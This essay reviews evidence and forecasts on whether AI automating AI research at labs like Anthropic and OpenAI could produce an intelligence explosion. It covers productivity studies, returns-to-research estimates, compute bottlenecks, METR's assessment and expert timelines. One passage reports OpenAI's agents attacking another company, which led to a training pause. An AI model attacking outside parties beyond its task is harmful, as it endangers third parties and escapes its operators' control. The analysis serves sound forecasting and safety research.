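Counting code avoids faulty self-reports but doesn't measure what the code is worth. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This suggests that the extra code worked, though developers could also have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

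Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Much of the gain in coding was therefore lost before it led to software that people used. AI research has similar steps between code and a better model, including experiments that take time and often fail.

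Still, a large rise in code can mean a substantial gain in research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that 8 times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done overall, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. One standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work is

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s),

where s is the importance of code. If the amount of other work stays the same and s is one-third, 8 times as much code doubles research output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. If the extra code is worth only as much as 4 times the old amount, output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is the most doubtful, since Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain.

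### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace might rise no further, as happens when people keep contributing and the loop passes on half of each gain. METR's figures fit this outcome about as well as they fit the early stages of an explosion, but later figures would differ between the two. If an index that used to rise by 10 points a year rises by 19 points this year and 19 the next, AI has made progress faster, but progress is no longer accelerating. A rise of 36 points in the second year would mean it was still accelerating.

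The published estimates of the speed-up have risen, from 1.5 or more in Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 in METR's assessment. They do not clearly show that the speed-up itself kept rising, because each estimates the average pace since October 2025, with more data than the last, and METR's confidence interval includes all three. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, so further acceleration is possible. It found no bottleneck likely to prevent this in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

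METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic kept adding computers at roughly its earlier rate, and that growth still contributed to progress. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth. Whether this is possible depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which the index does not measure.

A company could test part of this by giving one research team each new model while keeping the team's staff and computers the same. Suppose the team works on making training more efficient and achieves a 10% gain in its first quarter. If the gains rise to 12% and then 15% as the models improve, better AI is more than making up for the growing difficulty of finding further gains. If they fall to 8% and then 6%, the difficulty is growing faster than better AI can offset it, even if the team accurately reports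 getting more done.

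## Estimates of diminishing returns and compute limits

Economists use the record of past research to estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the basic growth model, better AI can more than offset the growing difficulty of AI research only if r is above 1.

### What the history of research shows

If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, then

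r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort,

with both rates in natural logarithms. If efficiency triples every year while effort grows ninefold, r is 1.1/2.2, or 0.5.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity has fallen in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But r can be above 1 even when research productivity falls. Over about 40 years, transistor counts doubled some 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so r for chips, the number of doublings in transistor count per doubling of research effort, is about 5.

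In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied similar methods to software and estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision. However, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe the evidence across fields as imperfect and mixed.

Research effort is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two measures for language models. The first, the number of published papers on language processing, gave a central estimate of r above 1 with a very wide range. This count misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which today's language models use and which came largely from computer vision.

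Their second measure combined OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, with its computing power, which grew about 3.7-fold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency tripling each year, r is just below 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

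Software efficiency is just as hard to measure, because researchers have only an average growth rate, not a detailed record, and they disagree about the average. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from threefold a year for the first stage of training alone to tenfold a year for the whole process. Combining the tenfold estimate with OpenAI's inputs would raise r to 2, from just below 1.

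### From 1.4 to 1.2

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explained in 2025 why an explosion driven by software alone depends on r. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then gave r a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They started from the figure for computer vision and adjusted it for what might differ once AI does the research:

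| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Up, because efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Up, for later improvements such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds | 4 |
| Down, because computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Down, because new hardware no longer opens up new, easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Down, because returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

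Only the first figure comes directly from a history of research effort and results. The fifth row is based on comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition, one showing efficiency doubling every 9 months and the other every 16. Most of the remaining adjustments are judgements. Without the two upward adjustments, the calculation would give about 0.4.

Davidson and Houlden treat equal percentage changes in r as equally likely within their range, which implies a 58% chance that r is above 1. They expect r to keep falling as software improves. In their median case, progress speeds up at first, then begins to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few powers of ten.

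### When researchers have to share the computers

Davidson and Houlden's cut from 4 to 3 for limited computing power could be much too small, because AI researchers need computers for their experiments. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more computers than before, most of the researchers might be unable to test their ideas.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour, K the computing power for experiments, and F the effective research effort they produce together. If both inputs have equal weight,

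F = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = √(K × L). With K fixed at 1, more labour has these effects:

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

At a σ of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2L/(1 + L), so unlimited labour can at most double research effort. At a σ of 2, researchers can largely make up for scarce computers, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones.

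Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a decade of progress would take about four months.

When σ is 1, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share of research spending exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour's share is about a third, so r would have to exceed 3, and all their estimates of r are below that. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to account for the shortage of computing power. The disagreement over this adjustment matters more than the difference between their starting estimates.

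Interviews with AI researchers suggest the smaller cut could be right. According to Forethought, researchers said their progress would slow by 40% if they had a tenth of their computing power. If σ were 1 and computing had two-thirds of the weight, it would slow by nearly 80%. But the researchers were guessing about a situation most of them had probably never faced.

### Why the same data gave opposite answers

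Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace staff with computers will buy many more computers per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. The size of this response gives an estimate of σ.

They found a σ of 2.58 when they measured computing in ordinary units, which would make a software explosion plausible. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model each company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

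The two results differ because computing became cheaper while leading models became much larger. If the price of computing falls by 90% but a leading model needs 1,000 times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs 100 times as much as before. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the total amount of computing is what matters, this suggests that computing could replace staff, because the companies bought far more of it as its price fell. But if large experiments are what matter, the companies spent more on them even as they became more expensive, which suggests that the companies could not do without them.

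The data are too weak to settle which is right, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research used a third as much computing as training at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption held the number of large experiments constant, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so experiments used about nine times as much computing as final training rather than a third as much.

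### Progress that needed larger computers

Computing power may also limit how useful a new algorithm is once someone has found it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Over a decade, those rates compound to gains of about 9,500-fold and 58-fold. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore depended on having bigger computers.

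Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. In that situation, an AI with a fixed set of computers would gain no capability by discovering better algorithms.

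They also caution against taking this case too literally, because companies expected to have more computing power each year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. An AI with a fixed amount of computing power would have a strong reason to look for such algorithms, though nobody knows how many exist.

### Whether the loop is strong enough today

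In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates into one test. The loop sustains itself if

r × (research gain per point of capability) × (points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and count each increase in efficiency by a factor of e, about 2.7, as one unit. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling each year. Past models suggest that one unit of efficiency adds about 6.5 points, so to pass the test, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

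The observed gain is smaller than 15% a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain of 15% a point would have made research about 9 times as productive.

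They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. An average gain per point can hide this trend. For example, if AI had multiplied productivity by 1.4 over the first 8 points and by a total of 4 by the end, each of the last 8 points would have added 14%, which is almost enough for the loop to sustain itself.

The threshold is as uncertain as r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the observed gain. Cunningham and colleagues did not measure r separately for this test, so their conclusion depends heavily on assuming that efficiency and effort both grow threefold a year.

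Another calculation in the same paper makes the threshold look harder to reach. Older data suggest that one more point of capability has the same effect as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The benefit to research as a whole is this figure multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even if the figure is 30%, that share would have to be just over half to reach the threshold. AI companies do not publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

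### A loop five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates with the same model that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15% divided by 9%). If their other numbers are right, Naam's estimate would mean that AI had made research between 1.3 and 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than 4 times. That is plausible if most of individual engineers' gains are lost before they reach the company's results.

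Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents at once solves problems faster but helps much less with solving harder ones. METR compared how well agents and people could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people could keep making improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed. Cunningham compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the lower branches.

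The economist Noah Smith, who published both of Naam's essays, says he is agnostic. His *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises the debate that followed. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite, because AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to outstanding within a few years. In both fields, persistence helps and machines can check many of the results. Patel calculates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much each week as a person, by working faster and around the clock.

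Patel's argument is a good reason to expect the gain per point to rise, since today's figures come from AI that mostly assists people, but it doesn't remove the computing limit. In the formula with equal weights, 50 times as much labour raises research effort 16-fold if σ is 2 and just under twofold if σ is 0.5.

### What METR's findings change

METR assessed Anthropic in November, after both estimates were made. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. A rough conversion of these figures into a gain per point has a low and a high version. The low version spreads AI's contribution over all 16 points. The high version assumes that the contribution came within 8 points and only through software, which Davidson and Houlden take to have produced half of earlier progress.

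| Pace compared with before | Gain per point, low version | Gain per point, high version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.4% | 5% |
| 2 times | 4% | 13% |
| 3 times | 6% | 20% |

The middle row, METR's best guess, suggests that the loop is about 1.3 to 4 times too weak to pass the test, which makes Naam's estimate look too pessimistic. But the top row is compatible with Naam's estimate, and the high version of the bottom row passes the test. All of these figures may be somewhat low, because part of the extra research effort goes into problems that have become harder and doesn't show up as faster progress.

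METR's findings also don't show whether r has changed. *Iron Makes Iron* notes that some critics attribute Anthropic's progress to even faster growth in its spending on computing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but research effort also includes computing for experiments and for running AI agents. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If such spending makes total effort grow fivefold a year while efficiency triples, r is about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 23%. A doubled pace of progress could then mean that the company is paying far more for each improvement.

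### Signs in the wider economy

A self-improvement loop strong enough to transform the economy should eventually show up in ordinary economic statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes looking for it there, using the same kind of formula but with information technology and the economy's other inputs in place of labour and experiments.

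In the equal-weight example, an input that becomes 100 times more plentiful earns 91% of total income if σ is 2, but only 1% if σ is 0.5, because the scarce input then becomes so valuable. If an economic singularity were approaching, computers and software should therefore make up a growing share of capital, capital should take a growing share of income, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found that some indicators, including capital's share of income, had moved in the predicted direction but most had not, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

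More recent evidence also supports this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But such effects would probably appear late, because a loop of AI improving AI can become self-sustaining inside one company first.

### Experiments that could settle the numbers

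Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. A company could randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much they discover. Other experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and measure how much of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data.

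Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both the labour and the computing power that research teams receive. A company could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of hiring more people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Doubling labour may be too small a change to be informative. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, a difference that noise could easily hide. With ten times the labour, effort rises 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if σ is 2. A tenfold increase is much easier to arrange with AI agents than with human staff. Testing new algorithms at full scale is the hardest experiment to arrange, because it needs as much computing power as training a leading model, which only a few companies have.

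## What researchers expect, and how earlier forecasts have fared

Without such experiments, the case for or against an explosion rests partly on what informed people expect. Their opinions are most useful when they have seen evidence that outsiders have not, or when their earlier forecasts have been accurate.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

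All but two of the experts interviewed for the paper were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automation. The other two disliked the term. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) overstated this finding, reporting that all but two said automation could lead to an explosion. Researchers in 16 of the interviews doubted that growth would be explosive, because of technical constraints such as a shortage of computing power. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Most participants therefore seem to have thought an explosion possible, but not necessarily likely.

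Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. That forecast has held up well so far, since agents in the shadow evaluations a year later were good at engineering but gave up on promising ideas too early.

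The way Field and colleagues found their participants probably made the group more worried than AI researchers in general. They invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Seven participants had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight came from conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts from MATS, a training programme in AI safety.

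The interviews by Field and colleagues are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Of those interviewed, 80% considered automation a severe risk. The share could be that high even if only half of all AI researchers held this view, provided that they accepted interview invitations 20% of the time and the others accepted 5% of the time. Field and colleagues deliberately looked for people with contrary views and do not claim to have measured a consensus.

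### A forecasting experiment

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities instead. Their pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), had two groups: eight people with experience of forecasting AI or doing technical research on it, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting contests.

The main question was about effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. If a company uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

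This means fitting six years of progress into two. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, it would have grown a millionfold in total. To do the same in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

| Median estimate | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the threefold speed-up | 20% | 8% |
| Chance if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
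| Chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year | over 18% | under 0.5% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, most of the disagreement about the speed-up would disappear, mainly because the superforecasters would move towards the experts. Both groups would still consider a threefold speed-up unlikely. The experts gave it a better than even chance only if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They apparently saw a large difference between completing research projects and taking over the whole job. AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks wouldn't change either group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

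These medians could easily have been different with other participants. With eight people, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so it can change a lot if one person gives a different answer.

The last two-year period that would count begins in January 2027. If progress in 2027 were twice as fast as the 2018–2024 average, progress in 2028 would have to be four times as fast as that average for the period to count. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which suggests that 8% was too low. But that finding is based on test scores at one company and a comparison with a more recent period, so it can't be converted directly into effective compute.

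### Clark's 2028 and Kwa's 2032

*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that Clark put the chance at 30% by 2027. Clark did not expect it to happen in 2026.

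The forecast relies mainly on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. AI did less well at fine-tuning small language models. On PostTrainBench, models fine-tuned by the best AI systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for those fine-tuned by human researchers.

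Clark argues that most progress in AI comes from methodical engineering, in which people make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it, so AI could automate its own development without ever having a radical new idea. In May 2026, Clark saw only faint signs of creativity in AI, such as one mildly interesting result from an attempt on about 700 mathematical problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six months later greatly strengthens the evidence for creativity, at least in fields where a machine can check the answer. It is weaker evidence that AI can judge which research is worth doing.

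With a few weeks of 2026 left, Clark's expectation for this year looks correct. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found in November that people still set the broad direction of research at AI companies and make the major decisions about training and releasing models. Clark also thought that a model behind the frontier might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. The period for that prediction runs until 2028.

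Two guesses about METR's time horizon are easier to check. One company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 thought the horizon would reach 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings of about four months each, or around spring 2027. Clark mentions that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it reasonable to expect about 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 40 hours in about January 2027 and 100 hours in about June. The researcher's guess would then be a few months too late and Cotra's about six months too early. METR has changed its tasks since both guesses, so small differences are not very informative.

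Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model gives a later date than Clark's forecast. According to METR, it simplifies another group's model to eight parameters and predicts that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Clark's 60% implies a median date before the end of 2028, even though his test, no human involvement, sounds harder than 99% automation. Kwa's forecast cannot be checked for years, but METR has since found evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, which would probably bring the date forward.

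### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports that chief executive Sam Altman called the 2028 date an internal goal that the company might completely fail to meet.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim is plausible if an intern may need frequent help, but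 the company both defined the goal and judged whether it had met it.

OpenAI measured how long its AI agents ran, in eight-hour days, and reported 3.1 agent days for each human workday in mid-August. Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 in November. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the agents as producing more than three days of research output for every day a human researcher worked. However, OpenAI measured running time rather than output, so an agent that spends a day on a failed experiment counts as much as one that succeeds. Use of agents clearly grew quickly, but the amount of useful research may have grown much less.

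The researcher goal is harder because, as Kahn explains, the system would set its own research questions and need less supervision. In August, high-level planning was still a very small part of what OpenAI's agents did. Pistillo and colleagues say AI companies expect to hand over all AI research and development to AI systems, including the final decisions, in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's stated goal is less extreme because its automated researcher would still work under human supervision.

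OpenAI could also miss the date because it chose to slow down for safety, which would not show that the goal was technically out of reach. In July, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common.

### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI takes over AI research and causes an intelligence explosion in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, while his median was already 2028. The team's later forecasts first moved back and then forward:

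| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its programmers | late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | mid-2028 |
| Before METR's November report | Eli Lifland | AI that can take over AI research | about 2030 |
| After METR's report | Eli Lifland | The same | 2027 |

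AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) delayed the expected date for full automation of programming by three to five years, partly because the team now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed some of this change, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly more.

If METR is right about Anthropic, lowering the expected speed-up was a mistake. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had put the probability of the acceleration that followed at only about 4%. Anyone who had thought a rival model that gave it a 40% chance equally credible should now favour the rival by ten to one, although one surprise does not prove a forecast wrong.

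The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated the longer timelines as a vindication, and said in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025) that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2027. Marcus could still be right, but the AI 2027 team has since shortened its timelines again, so its earlier revision was weak support for his forecast.

The team now says that AI's speedup of research is about five months ahead of the original scenario. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents can reliably complete is growing much more slowly than in the scenario. Both claims can be true, because AI could greatly speed up research by doing many short tasks.

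According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's best guesses are that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which implies a factor of about 1.8. If the true pace were instead 1.3 times as fast as before, the bottom of METR's range, AI's factor would be 1.24 and Greenblatt's forecast would be right. Ord's lower estimate of the acceleration gives a factor of about 1.32, just above Greenblatt's range. The forecast was probably too low, but it is unclear by how much.

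### What expert opinion adds when data are secret

AI companies decide for themselves what to disclose about automation, and each uses its own measures. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that better estimates of diminishing returns would require private data on how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. People who have seen such data can tell outsiders whether the published figures are misleading, even if they cannot reveal the details.

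Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, expect AI to automate most AI research and development within a few years and think an explosion is possible. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there is no other bottleneck. But they take their estimates of r from published research and call the evidence on computing limits mixed. Because all 22 have read the same studies, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 22 independent measurements would be.

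A forecast by someone who works at an AI company does not necessarily use inside information. Clark says that the 2028 forecast draws mainly on public evidence, so outsiders can check most of the reasoning. The *AI 2027* team's latest forecasts depend more on METR's report than on any other source, so treating them as separate support for METR's finding would count the same evidence twice.

Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Marcus called scenarios such as *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for companies that want to raise money. A start-up founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that doing so depends on managing investors' expectations. But companies can also have reasons to understate progress. Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up too low, according to METR, at a time when a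 higher figure would have required the company to strengthen its security.

The split between company researchers and academics may partly reflect who joins each group and what they feel able to say, as well as what company researchers have seen. Some of the interviewees said that researchers who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the leading companies. Academics may be reluctant to discuss an intelligence explosion because colleagues might think them cranks.

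A record of accurate predictions would help outsiders decide how much to trust people with inside knowledge. The private data that Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of how a future model would perform. If companies published such forecasts after releasing the models, outsiders could compare the forecasts with the results.
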